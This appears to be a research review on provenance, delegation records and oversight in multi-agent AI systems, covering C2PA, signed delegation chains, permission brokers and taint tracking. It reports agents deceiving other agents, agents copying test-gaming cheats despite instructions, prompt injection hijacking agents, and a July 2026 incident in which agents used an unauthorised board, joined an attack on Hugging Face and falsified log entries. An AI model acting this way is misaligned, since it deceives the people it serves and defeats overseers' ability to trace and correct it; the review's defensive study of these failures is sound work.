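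When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, the student's agent deceived the professor's every time, and the reverse also always worked. When one of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the deception worked 30% of the time in one direction and 20% in the other. The researchers had refined their prompts on the GPT-5.4 pair, so a more determined attacker might do better against a pair that includes Claude. Some agents went ahead even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation.

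The relaying agent did nothing wrong by any ordinary standard. It was genuine, it had authority to write for its principal, and it believed what it passed on, so far as an agent can believe anything. A valid signature would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed that the message came from that agent, which it did.

The recipient needed to check whether the sender was in a position to know what it claimed. Chugh and colleagues give the example of a course deadline, which the instructor's agent may announce but a student's agent may not. Jøsang's point that trust has a purpose also applies to statements. An agent that is the best authority on its principal's calendar can be no authority on anyone else's. In one run where the attack failed, the professor's agent asked for verification and offered another time, which took almost no effort.

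### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents also pass on ways of working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade this cheating. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

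Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, but seeing accepted cheats also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models.

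The "accepted" label was true in the narrow sense that the code had passed an automatic check that its output matched. Agents often cited the label in their written reasoning as a sign that the method was allowed, so it worked like a vouch that readers take to cover more than it does.

Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. When the only change was an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it, so the label accounted for only part of the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code still showed a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated.

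Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code from six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, when 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this may not be imitation, because in a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

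Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Claude models in general are immune.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record already listed it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

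## Signed outputs and delegation records: who sent a message, and on whose authority

None of these failures needed a forged message. On an open network, a recipient must also check whether a message comes from the agent it names and whether anyone asked that agent to act. The recipient can use digital signatures for the first check and signed records of delegation for much of the second.

These signatures work like PGP's, with a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The program signs the message's hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two messages with the same one. A valid signature therefore shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. As with Blake's mail program, it doesn't show whether the message is true or original, or whether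 a person wrote it.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, applies signatures to images, video, audio and documents. Its standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file. C2PA (2025) describes three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file. Every manifest needs a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file.
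- **The claim** connects these assertions to the signer.
- **The claim signature** makes later changes to the manifest detectable.

When someone edits the file, software that supports the standard can add a new manifest that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". A photo of a failed carbon monoxide alarm could therefore carry a record of which camera took it and which program cropped it.

A signer needs a certificate from a certificate authority confirming who holds the signing key. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts, and any organisation that meets its requirements can join. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checker reports "Trusted" if the record is intact and the signer is on the list, and "Valid" if the record is intact but the signer may not be. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

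C2PA doesn't verify whether the recorded history is true, so "trusted" is a misleading word here. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature also can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

A genuine signer can also sign false content. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that months later one approved checker still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. They also changed the location recorded in a Google Pixel photo without breaking its signature, because the camera leaves that part of the file unprotected. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet, which seems right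 while approved checkers give conflicting results for the same file.

Credentials are also useful only if they reach the viewer. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms on 21 September 2026. YouTube accepted only the eight videos. The next day, they counted how many uploads had an AI label. They also cite an earlier test by the news outlet Indicator, which used tools from only three companies.

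| Platform | Files labelled | Share | Indicator's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | About half |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% | – |

The platforms seem to have improved, but they still missed many easy cases, since 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. TikTok lists C2PA data among its detection methods, yet it labelled neither of the files from OpenAI's tools, which add that data.

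The platforms also removed most of these signs from the uploaded files, leaving only those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that even a screenshot can remove a credential, so the company also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A watermark holds little information, but it can help a checker find a fuller record stored elsewhere.

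C2PA advises people to be cautious with files that have missing credentials. As long as platforms routinely strip credentials, that advice applies to almost everything people see on them, so Alice can learn very little about a photo from a missing credential.

### Signing what an agent releases

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, apply signatures to agents that delegate work to other agents. After an incident, an investigator may want to know which service released a message and whether another service really delegated the work to it. Their design has a layer of evidence for each question.

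In the first layer, the service that hosts an agent (the deployer) signs a record of each output. The record contains the output's hash, the names of the agent and deployer, creation and expiry times, and a single-use random number. The agent never holds the signing key and can't fill in these fields, so a malicious web page that takes control of the agent can't make it sign as somebody else.

The second layer connects the records into a chain. Each record refers to its parent, the record of the agent that did the hiring, and states its own depth in the chain. A verifier then checks the following:

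1. **Origin.** The deployer must be on the verifier's list of approved deployers, and its key and the record must still be valid. The signature and the output's hash must match.
2. **Reuse.** The verifier rejects a record whose random number it has seen before.
3. **Parentage.** Each record must match the parent it refers to. If someone removes, replaces or edits a record in the middle, the next one no longer matches.
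4. **Depth.** If the last record gives its depth as three, the verifier must have three records. This exposes a chain with a missing end.
5. **Number of children.** An agent might hire more helpers than it should, and each helper's record would still look correct. The parent's record therefore needs a signed limit, and the verifier has to count the children it sees.

Liu and Yu compare three ways to record parentage. In a signed linked list, the child's record includes a hash of the parent's. A Merkle chain uses one combined hash of all the earlier records. In both, only the child's deployer signs the link. In a co-signed directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links without loops, both deployers sign the link whenever an agent hires another deployer's agent.

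The second signature matters if someone steals a key. Suppose a thief has the key of a small translation service and wants people to believe that a bank's agent hired the service. Under the first two designs, he can name the hash of any record he has seen from the bank's agent as the parent and sign. Under the third, he would also need the bank's signature.

| What the thief has | What he attempts | Only the child signs | Both sign |
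|---|---|---|---|
| The child's key | Claim a parent that never hired the child | Succeeds | Fails |
| The parent's key | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| One deployer's key | Rewrite the end of a chain that lies wholly within that deployer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both keys | Invent a link between the two | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The verifier also has to trust the deployer's software, the list of approved deployers, and its own program. A dishonest deployer can sign an output that its agent never produced, although the signature makes it hard for the deployer to deny releasing it.

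Liu and Yu tested their verifiers on 27,000 tampered chains, and the verifiers rejected every one. Liu and Yu present this as a check that the code follows the design, since the test covers only the kinds of tampering they thought of.

In a more realistic test on a laptop, one agent hired another, which called a tool and wrote an answer with a small language model. All 30 tasks passed verification under each design tested. The average task took 771 milliseconds without records, 826 with the linked list and 813 with the co-signed design. The co-signed design does more work than the linked list, so its lower time is probably due to chance, but the delay from either design is clearly small. On three cloud machines, creating a co-signed chain took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0.

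Those times leave out encrypted connections, and Liu and Yu ran every service themselves. Independent companies would also have to keep their signing services online, because the hiring fails if the parent's deployer doesn't answer.

### Narrowing authority at each step

These chains show who hired whom, but the verifier doesn't check whether an agent stayed within its permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi focus on that question in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026). They assume an attacker can control everything an agent's model writes, for example by planting instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection). The system should still keep the agent within the authority it received.

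They derive eight requirements and compare them with the default settings of three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Requirement | The three toolkits | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a human's grant | No | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
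| A stolen credential is useless to the thief | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to a delegation chain | No | No |
| Software outside the model enforces the rules | No | Partly |

The toolkits aren't presented as controlling authority, so the first column shows how much work they leave to developers. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph and judged the rest from code or specifications. Their paper rates MCP inconsistently across two tables on changing keys, revocation and logs, but both tables rate it as doing nothing to narrow authority. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but anyone can check their readings of public code and standards.

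Their own solution is a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools. When one agent hires another, the broker issues the new agent a token that lists its permissions. These must be a subset of the hiring agent's permissions:

translator's permissions ⊆ search agent's permissions ⊆ assistant's permissions

The token works only for the agent that received it, and the broker checks it before every action.

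In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked helper with a copy of the main agent's credential could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average. The gap is this large because the simulated tasks were tiny and the copied credential covered everything. The more useful result is that, with the broker, adding tools to the system doesn't give the helper any more power. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked when the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

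Narrowing each grant doesn't limit what several grants add up to. An agent with a £2 allowance could hire ten helpers and give each a £2 limit, which respects the subset rule but allows £20 of spending. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies limiting such totals as one of the main unsolved problems.

### From Alice to the translator

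Suppose Alice asks her assistant whether laboratory tests support the post about carbon monoxide alarms. The assistant hires a search agent, which finds a German test report and hires a translator. A different company hosts each of the three agents. If their systems combined Liu and Yu's signed records with Dantuluri and Sundi's narrowing permissions, the evidence would look like this:

| | Assistant | Search agent | Translator |
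|---|---|---|---|
| Authority comes from | Alice | Assistant | Search agent |
| Permissions | Search the web, order translations, read Alice's receipts, spend £5 | Search the web, order translations, spend £2 | Translate one document for up to 50p |
| Expires | 6 pm | 5 pm | 4.30 pm |
| Signed output | The search request | The German report, with a request to translate it | The English translation |
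| Parent record | None | The assistant's | The search agent's |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Who signs the link to the parent | – | Hosts of the assistant and search agent | Hosts of the search agent and translator |

A verifier starts with the translation and works back. The translation's hash matches the translator's record, so the translator's host released exactly this text. The record gives a depth of three, which matches the number of records. Both hosts signed each link, each set of permissions falls within the one before, and Alice granted the first. If the translator had tried to read her receipts or charge £3, the broker would have refused.

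The verifier can't tell whether the translation is accurate. If the translator left out "in damp rooms", every check would still pass. But the search agent's record covers the German text, so Alice can have that text translated again and find out where the words disappeared. The records don't show whether the report came from a laboratory, which would need the laboratory's own signature, or whether the search agent ignored three better reports.

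The assistant's answer to Alice would be a fourth output. Its host could sign that too, but the signature wouldn't show that the answer agrees with the translation.

### Revoking authority

Suppose Alice cancels the task at 4 pm. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, revoking the assistant's token also invalidates the tokens that depend on it, so the broker refuses the translator's next request even though the translator's permission would have lasted until 4.30. Revocation doesn't recover any money the agents have already spent.

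This works because one broker checks every action. When independent companies do their own checking, each has to learn that a key or token is no longer valid, and the Nikon case shows how easily that can fail. Liu and Yu's prototype lets a verifier block a key but has no way to tell other verifiers. Short expiry times help, since a stolen credential that lasts half an hour can be misused for at most that long.

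A stolen key also casts doubt on records signed before the theft. They should still count, but the thief can backdate new records to look like them. The usual defence is for an independent service to certify the time of signing. C2PA uses such services, but Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on a signed image without invalidating the signature.

An agent can become unsafe before anyone has revoked its authority, so *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If the translator's host reported hidden instructions in the German document, the system could restrict the search agent's work for Alice without affecting its work for other customers. The proposal depends on someone detecting the problem, and the paper illustrates it with worked examples rather than experiments.

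### Responsibility instead of opinions

In a social chain, Alice trusts a stranger because Ruth thinks well of someone who thinks well of him. Each step is an opinion, so her confidence should fall as the chain gets longer. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants by which authority passes from a principal, here Alice, to an agent and on to further agents. These grants don't depend on anyone's opinion. The assistant's host either signed the hiring of the search agent or it didn't, so a long chain is as valid as a short one if every link is valid.

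Sybils are also less useful here. The translator could create a hundred extra identities and have them praise one another, but none would have any authority from Alice unless the translator passed on part of its own.

The chain also shows whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework in which each agent checks the work of those it hired and passes their signed statements up with its own. If the translator's mistake costs Alice money, the assistant's side holds the search agent responsible under their agreement, and the search agent seeks compensation from the translator.

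Tomašev and colleagues worry that responsibility could still be lost in a long chain of delegation, because no user can audit agents several steps down. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. This is sensible for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, but it requires more than signatures. A company has to be willing to accept the liability, and a court has to be able to enforce it.

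### Who keeps the list?

Someone must decide which keys count, and whoever does has a lot of power. C2PA's list could disadvantage makers of small cameras and free software. Liu and Yu's design also fails if attackers can add themselves to the list of deployers.

Liu and Yu reply that no global authority is needed, because each verifier can keep its own list, much as a web browser keeps a list of the certificate authorities it accepts. Similarly, GnuPG users choose whose signatures count. But two verifiers with different lists may disagree about the same chain, and most people will accept whatever list comes with their software.

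A blockchain could hold a shared list that no single party owns. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, support using a blockchain for identities and permissions, but accept that it can't determine whether information is true. It also doesn't settle who should be on the list. Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004, and most of its entries are placeholders. Several competing lists with published rules would probably be better than one compulsory list or none.

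### Privacy and anonymity

A record that makes people accountable can also expose them. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency about AI, describes a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA software. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. In Masnick's retelling on Techdirt, she later wants to anonymously send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. The file's credentials could identify her, even though she never used AI.

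*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or with full anonymity. A photographer who documents human rights abuses could prove that she works for a particular news agency without revealing who she is. Even the agency couldn't identify her, so no government could force it to. Viewers would then rely on the agency's reputation when judging the picture, but if a picture turned out to be fake, the agency couldn't find out which photographer had signed it.

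That is a good solution for people whose employer offers such a system. It helps the filmmaker less, since she works alone and may not know what her software adds to a file. The safest default would be to leave out personal names unless the user chooses to include them.

Protecting privacy can also weaken security. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional because an online check can reveal to the certificate authority which signer's work somebody is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that checkers could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which would protect both the viewer's privacy and the signature's security. C2PA's specification currently forbids this.

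Delegation chains have the same problem. Anyone who sees Alice's whole chain learns which services she used and perhaps why. The translator needs confirmation that somebody authorised the job and will pay for it, but it doesn't need her name. A pseudonym at the start of the chain would be enough, as long as a court or her assistant's host could connect it to her in a serious dispute.

### When a genuine agent has been misled

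Even a perfect chain of authority doesn't protect an agent from malicious instructions in what it reads. Suppose the German web page contains a hidden instruction to report that all alarms of this model are dangerous, and the search agent obeys. The agent's host signs the false report, the assistant's host has properly signed the hiring, and the report is within the scope of the task. Liu and Yu accept that their system would accurately record such an output but not block it.

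Narrow permissions limit the damage, because the hijacked search agent still can't read Alice's receipts or spend more than £2. Dantuluri and Sundi count this as blocking the attack, which is fair for theft or unauthorised payments. But the search agent's job is to report what it finds, so it needs no extra permission to send a false report.

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two maps, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it went. Alice's name is at the start of the first map, while the hidden instruction appears only in the second. Before an agent acts, the system should use both maps to check that the agent has permission and that the text prompting the action is allowed to trigger the use of that permission. The second map is much harder to draw because it has to trace influence through an agent's context, which signatures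 can't do.

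## Tracing content through agents, and what an overseer would need to see

Signatures can't trace influence. Suppose the search agent that Alice's assistant hired reads six web pages about carbon monoxide alarms, including the stranger's post, and writes one paragraph. The agent's host signs the paragraph and a list of the six pages. An investigator would then know what the agent read and wrote, but not which page any sentence came from, because a model reads its inputs together and writes new text.

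The post could affect the paragraph in several ways. The agent might copy the words "stops working after a year", which a text search would find. It might paraphrase them, writing that the alarm "has a service life of about twelve months". Or, if the post accuses the manufacturer of rigging its tests, the agent might leave out the manufacturer's page as a result. Nothing from the post would then appear in the paragraph, even though the post had changed what Alice reads.

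### How NeuroTaint follows text through an agent

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a program that looks for copying, paraphrase and influence in the log of a finished run. It adapts taint tracking, an older security technique that marks untrusted data and follows the marks through a program:

1. When the agent reads a web page, email or other outside source, NeuroTaint labels the text with an identifier for that source.
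2. It adds each tool call to a provenance graph, in which the links between calls carry the labels.
3. If the agent saves a note to its memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with the note. It restores them when the agent retrieves the note, even days later.
4. When the agent does something with outside effects, such as sending an email or writing a report, NeuroTaint checks every labelled source that could have reached that step. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for a match with any short part of a long page.
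5. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have done the same thing.

Suppose the agent saves a note on Monday that the alarm fails after a year, and on Thursday it recommends a replacement. Thursday's log would show only that the agent read its own note, but the stored labels would let an investigator trace the note back to the stranger's post.

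Only the last step can find a source that left no text behind, and it relies on a language model's guess about what the agent would have done. The model also outputs an estimate of its confidence, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability.

The NeuroTaint paper tests its system on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside text was meant to reach or influence the agent's action. The paper also compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that enforces rules about where data may go.

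| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 harmless scenarios | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (a combination of precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES did about as well as chance. It flags any path from an outside source to a sensitive action, so it also raises alarms about ordinary research tasks. But the comparison favours NeuroTaint, because Cai and colleagues built the test around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. On two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, the systems scored almost the same.

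NeuroTaint's precision would also be lower where real flows are rare, because it raised false alarms in 8% of the harmless scenarios. If 50 of 1,000 cases involved a real flow, it would flag about 47 of them along with 76 harmless ones, and only 38% of its alarms would be right. A strong model can help sort the alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also about eight of the 187 real flows.

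Suppose a claim passes through five agents and NeuroTaint has to detect it at each one. If the errors were independent, it would trace the whole chain with probability 0.935⁵, or about 71%. For flows it could recognise mainly by their meaning, recall was 0.882, which gives 53% over five agents.

The errors probably aren't independent. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that repeated rewriting or storage had made hard to recognise, and the text would become harder to recognise along a chain. But an investigator with all five logs could also compare the last message directly with the original post, and might find the connection even if a link between them was missed.

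The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, apparently because Opus often ignored the planted text. Those scenarios still counted as real flows, so the figure is a poor measure of how well NeuroTaint traces content through stronger models.

### LMLineage: finding a source for each sentence

In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) try to find a source for every sentence an agent writes, not just for actions with outside effects. Their system runs alongside the agent and needs no access to the model's internals. For each sentence, it finds the best-matching passage in each input document, then picks the one closest in meaning to the sentence. If that match is weak, it attributes part of the sentence to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's request and 28%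 to the model.

Their tests confirm that simple text matching is of little use here. Of 71 sentences that a model wrote after reading web pages, 69 scored below the usual plagiarism threshold on a standard measure of matching letters.

LMLineage identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them, and for 55% to 63% in tests that joined several tasks into longer sessions. There were only three types: the user's request, the web, and the model itself. The figures therefore don't show how often it found the right page or passage. Hou and colleagues also labelled one model's answers to ten Chinese questions and then used those labels to score other models' answers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

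LMLineage also measures resemblance, whereas NeuroTaint is designed to test for influence. If the stranger's post and the manufacturer's leaflet both say that the alarm lasts a year, LMLineage attributes the agent's sentence to whichever it resembles more, even if the agent relied on the other. It would also miss the post's influence if the post led the agent to leave the manufacturer's tests out of a paragraph.

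Even a correct trace doesn't show that a claim is well supported. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Their June 2026 survey covers 71 works, including NeuroTaint. None of the 25 benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects and any repair. The survey was selective, and no independent coder checked its ratings, so it may have missed such a test. But it suggests that nobody has yet measured how well a tool can follow a claim from a web page to an action and then help undo the damage.

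### Sending a claim's history along with it

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if each claim came with a record of its history. Cao and Dou (2026) tested such records in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by passing claims through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. Some agents received only text, while others also received the claim's source, evidence, level of support and path so far. The table gives the share of claims that still had the same meaning after the fifth agent.

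| | Text only | Text and history |
|---|---|---|
| The same model five times | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

This is a large improvement, but the history may not have caused all of it. Agents that received a history also had to return the claim in a separate field of a structured form, which may have encouraged them to copy it. A well-preserved claim can still be false. Cao and Dou deliberately used claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

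The agents also damaged some of the records. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time, so the record stayed intact throughout in at most 64.6% of those chains. Having software outside the agents carry the record would be safer than asking each model to retype it.

### What investigators could reconstruct after the July 2026 incident

All these methods assume that somebody has a log of what each agent read and wrote. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how outside investigators tried to establish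 which agents had written, read and acted on the messages.

The investigators had the contents of the main board and the logs of about 1,300 agent runs. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one. They traced six more to an agent but not to a specific action, and could not trace the last one. This result depended on OpenAI supplying nearly all the relevant logs. With an earlier set of about 285 logs, the investigators had identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack, and a closer search by OpenAI raised this to six.

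The names on the messages were weak evidence of who wrote them, because agents chose their own names and could post under someone else's, as one did by accident. Some agents later began to sign their messages, and the investigators matched 429 messages to 19 keys. But a valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, and nothing connected the key to a particular run.

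It was harder to find out who had read a message. The investigators had an AI model pick out up to ten important messages from each section of an agent's log, counting only those the agent had clearly responded to. This method would miss an agent that read a message and kept it in mind without responding.

The logs gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could make a reply appear to come before the question.

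Some agents had communicated elsewhere, most logs were missing a little of the agent's activity, and more than 7% of the logs contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out more convincing ones that it had missed.

There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. The work took six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of model use.

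### Eight guarantees for an overseer

An overseer would be much better off if the system kept the right records from the start. Each guarantee in the table would prevent a failure that the July incident or Alice's case illustrates.

| Guarantee | Failure it would prevent | Do current methods provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every message identifies the agent run that wrote it and the principal behind it | One agent posts under another's name | In part |
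| The log covers every channel | Agents use a message board that nobody is watching | In part, for known channels |
| The log shows the order of messages and who read them | Nobody can tell whether an agent had seen a warning before it acted | Order yes, readership rarely |
| Each message has a record of its sources and of what the agent changed | A summary loses the words "in damp rooms", and nobody can find out where | In part |
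| Reports with a common origin show the same evidence root | Alice counts five summaries of one post as five pieces of evidence | Hardly at all |
| Nothing an agent reads can give it permission to act | An agent obeys a message that falsely claims approval | Yes, if outside software checks every action |
| Nobody can alter the log unnoticed | An agent or its operator hides a mistake | Yes, once an entry is in the log |
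| A correction reaches every message that depends on the error | Ruth's friends go on believing the old version of the post | Not across separate systems |

**Authorship.** Signed outputs and delegation records already connect a message to a host, an agent and a principal, adding only a few milliseconds. They also need to identify the run, because a host may operate hundreds of copies of one agent, each having read different things. The identifier should stay the same after a restart. In the July incident, one agent lost part of its history and then found messages it didn't remember writing. Run identifiers would add little overhead, but they help only on channels that reject unsigned messages.

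*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that an overseer needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, because signatures can't reveal unrecorded events. For example, a firm could compare an agent's own list of sent emails with the mail server's list to find any the agent left out. This comparison would miss anything the agent sent by a route that avoids the mail server. To prevent that, the firm would have to block every route it doesn't record and keep looking for routes it had missed. Blocking routes would also make agents less useful.

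**Order and readership.** Storage limits would not prevent an overseer from logging what each agent reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a figure of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per logged event. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had read all 70,000 messages and files, a log of every reading would take about 43 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. An overseer could use such a log to tell that a message had reached an agent, but not whether it had any effect.

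NeuroTaint takes about a quarter of a second to check each unit of an agent's run, and each query it sends to a model about influence uses 457 tokens (fragments of words) on average. The bigger obstacle is that it needs the agent's full log, including its written reasoning, which the companies in a chain may refuse to share with one another. Keeping the original text beside each summary is simpler and lets a reader check the summary for missing words.

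Even a perfect trace could follow all five summaries back only as far as the stranger's post. If two posts relied on the same test and neither mentioned it, the agents' logs wouldn't reveal the connection. Someone would have to ask the people who wrote the posts how they knew. That takes human time for every claim, so it is realistic only for claims that matter a great deal.

The guarantee that current software provides best is the separation of authority from evidence. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which records can explain a past decision but never authorise a new action. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of why the separation matters. An agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before an email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission,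 so the email broke the firm's policy. The drawback is that every tool has to go through the controlling software, and people have to set permissions in advance and approve sensitive cases. Even then, a false message can change what an agent reports.

**Tamper-evident storage.** A hash-chained log links its entries the way Liu and Yu's signed records do, so changing or deleting an earlier entry breaks the chain. The operator could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless an outsider holds a recent hash. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), protecting each run's record this way added about 17% to storage, and a check took half a millisecond. Despite this small overhead, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that existing tracing systems offer such protection. A chain also can't show whether an entry was false when it was added. An agent could falsify an entry before it reaches the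 log, as some did in July, so the recorder has to run where the agent can't interfere with it.

Permanent logs also threaten privacy because they may contain passwords, confidential documents and private conversations. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents by default and can disclose single events. Wang and colleagues suggest that a permanent record of only the entries' order and connections might be enough to detect deletions. The contents could then be stored elsewhere and deleted by their owner.

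A correction can reach dependent content only through links that somebody has recorded or reconstructed. In Boots's experiment, notices that named the dependent reports worked better, but one program had kept the records for all twelve agents. Across separate systems, a correction would have to rely on tracing. If tracing recovers 71% of five-agent chains, the correction would miss the rest. The sender could instead notify everyone who had received the original, but many of them would never have used it.

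In Alice's case, a correction would require a lasting record of what Ruth's assistant had read and whom Ruth had told. Alice and Ruth may not want a company to keep that record.
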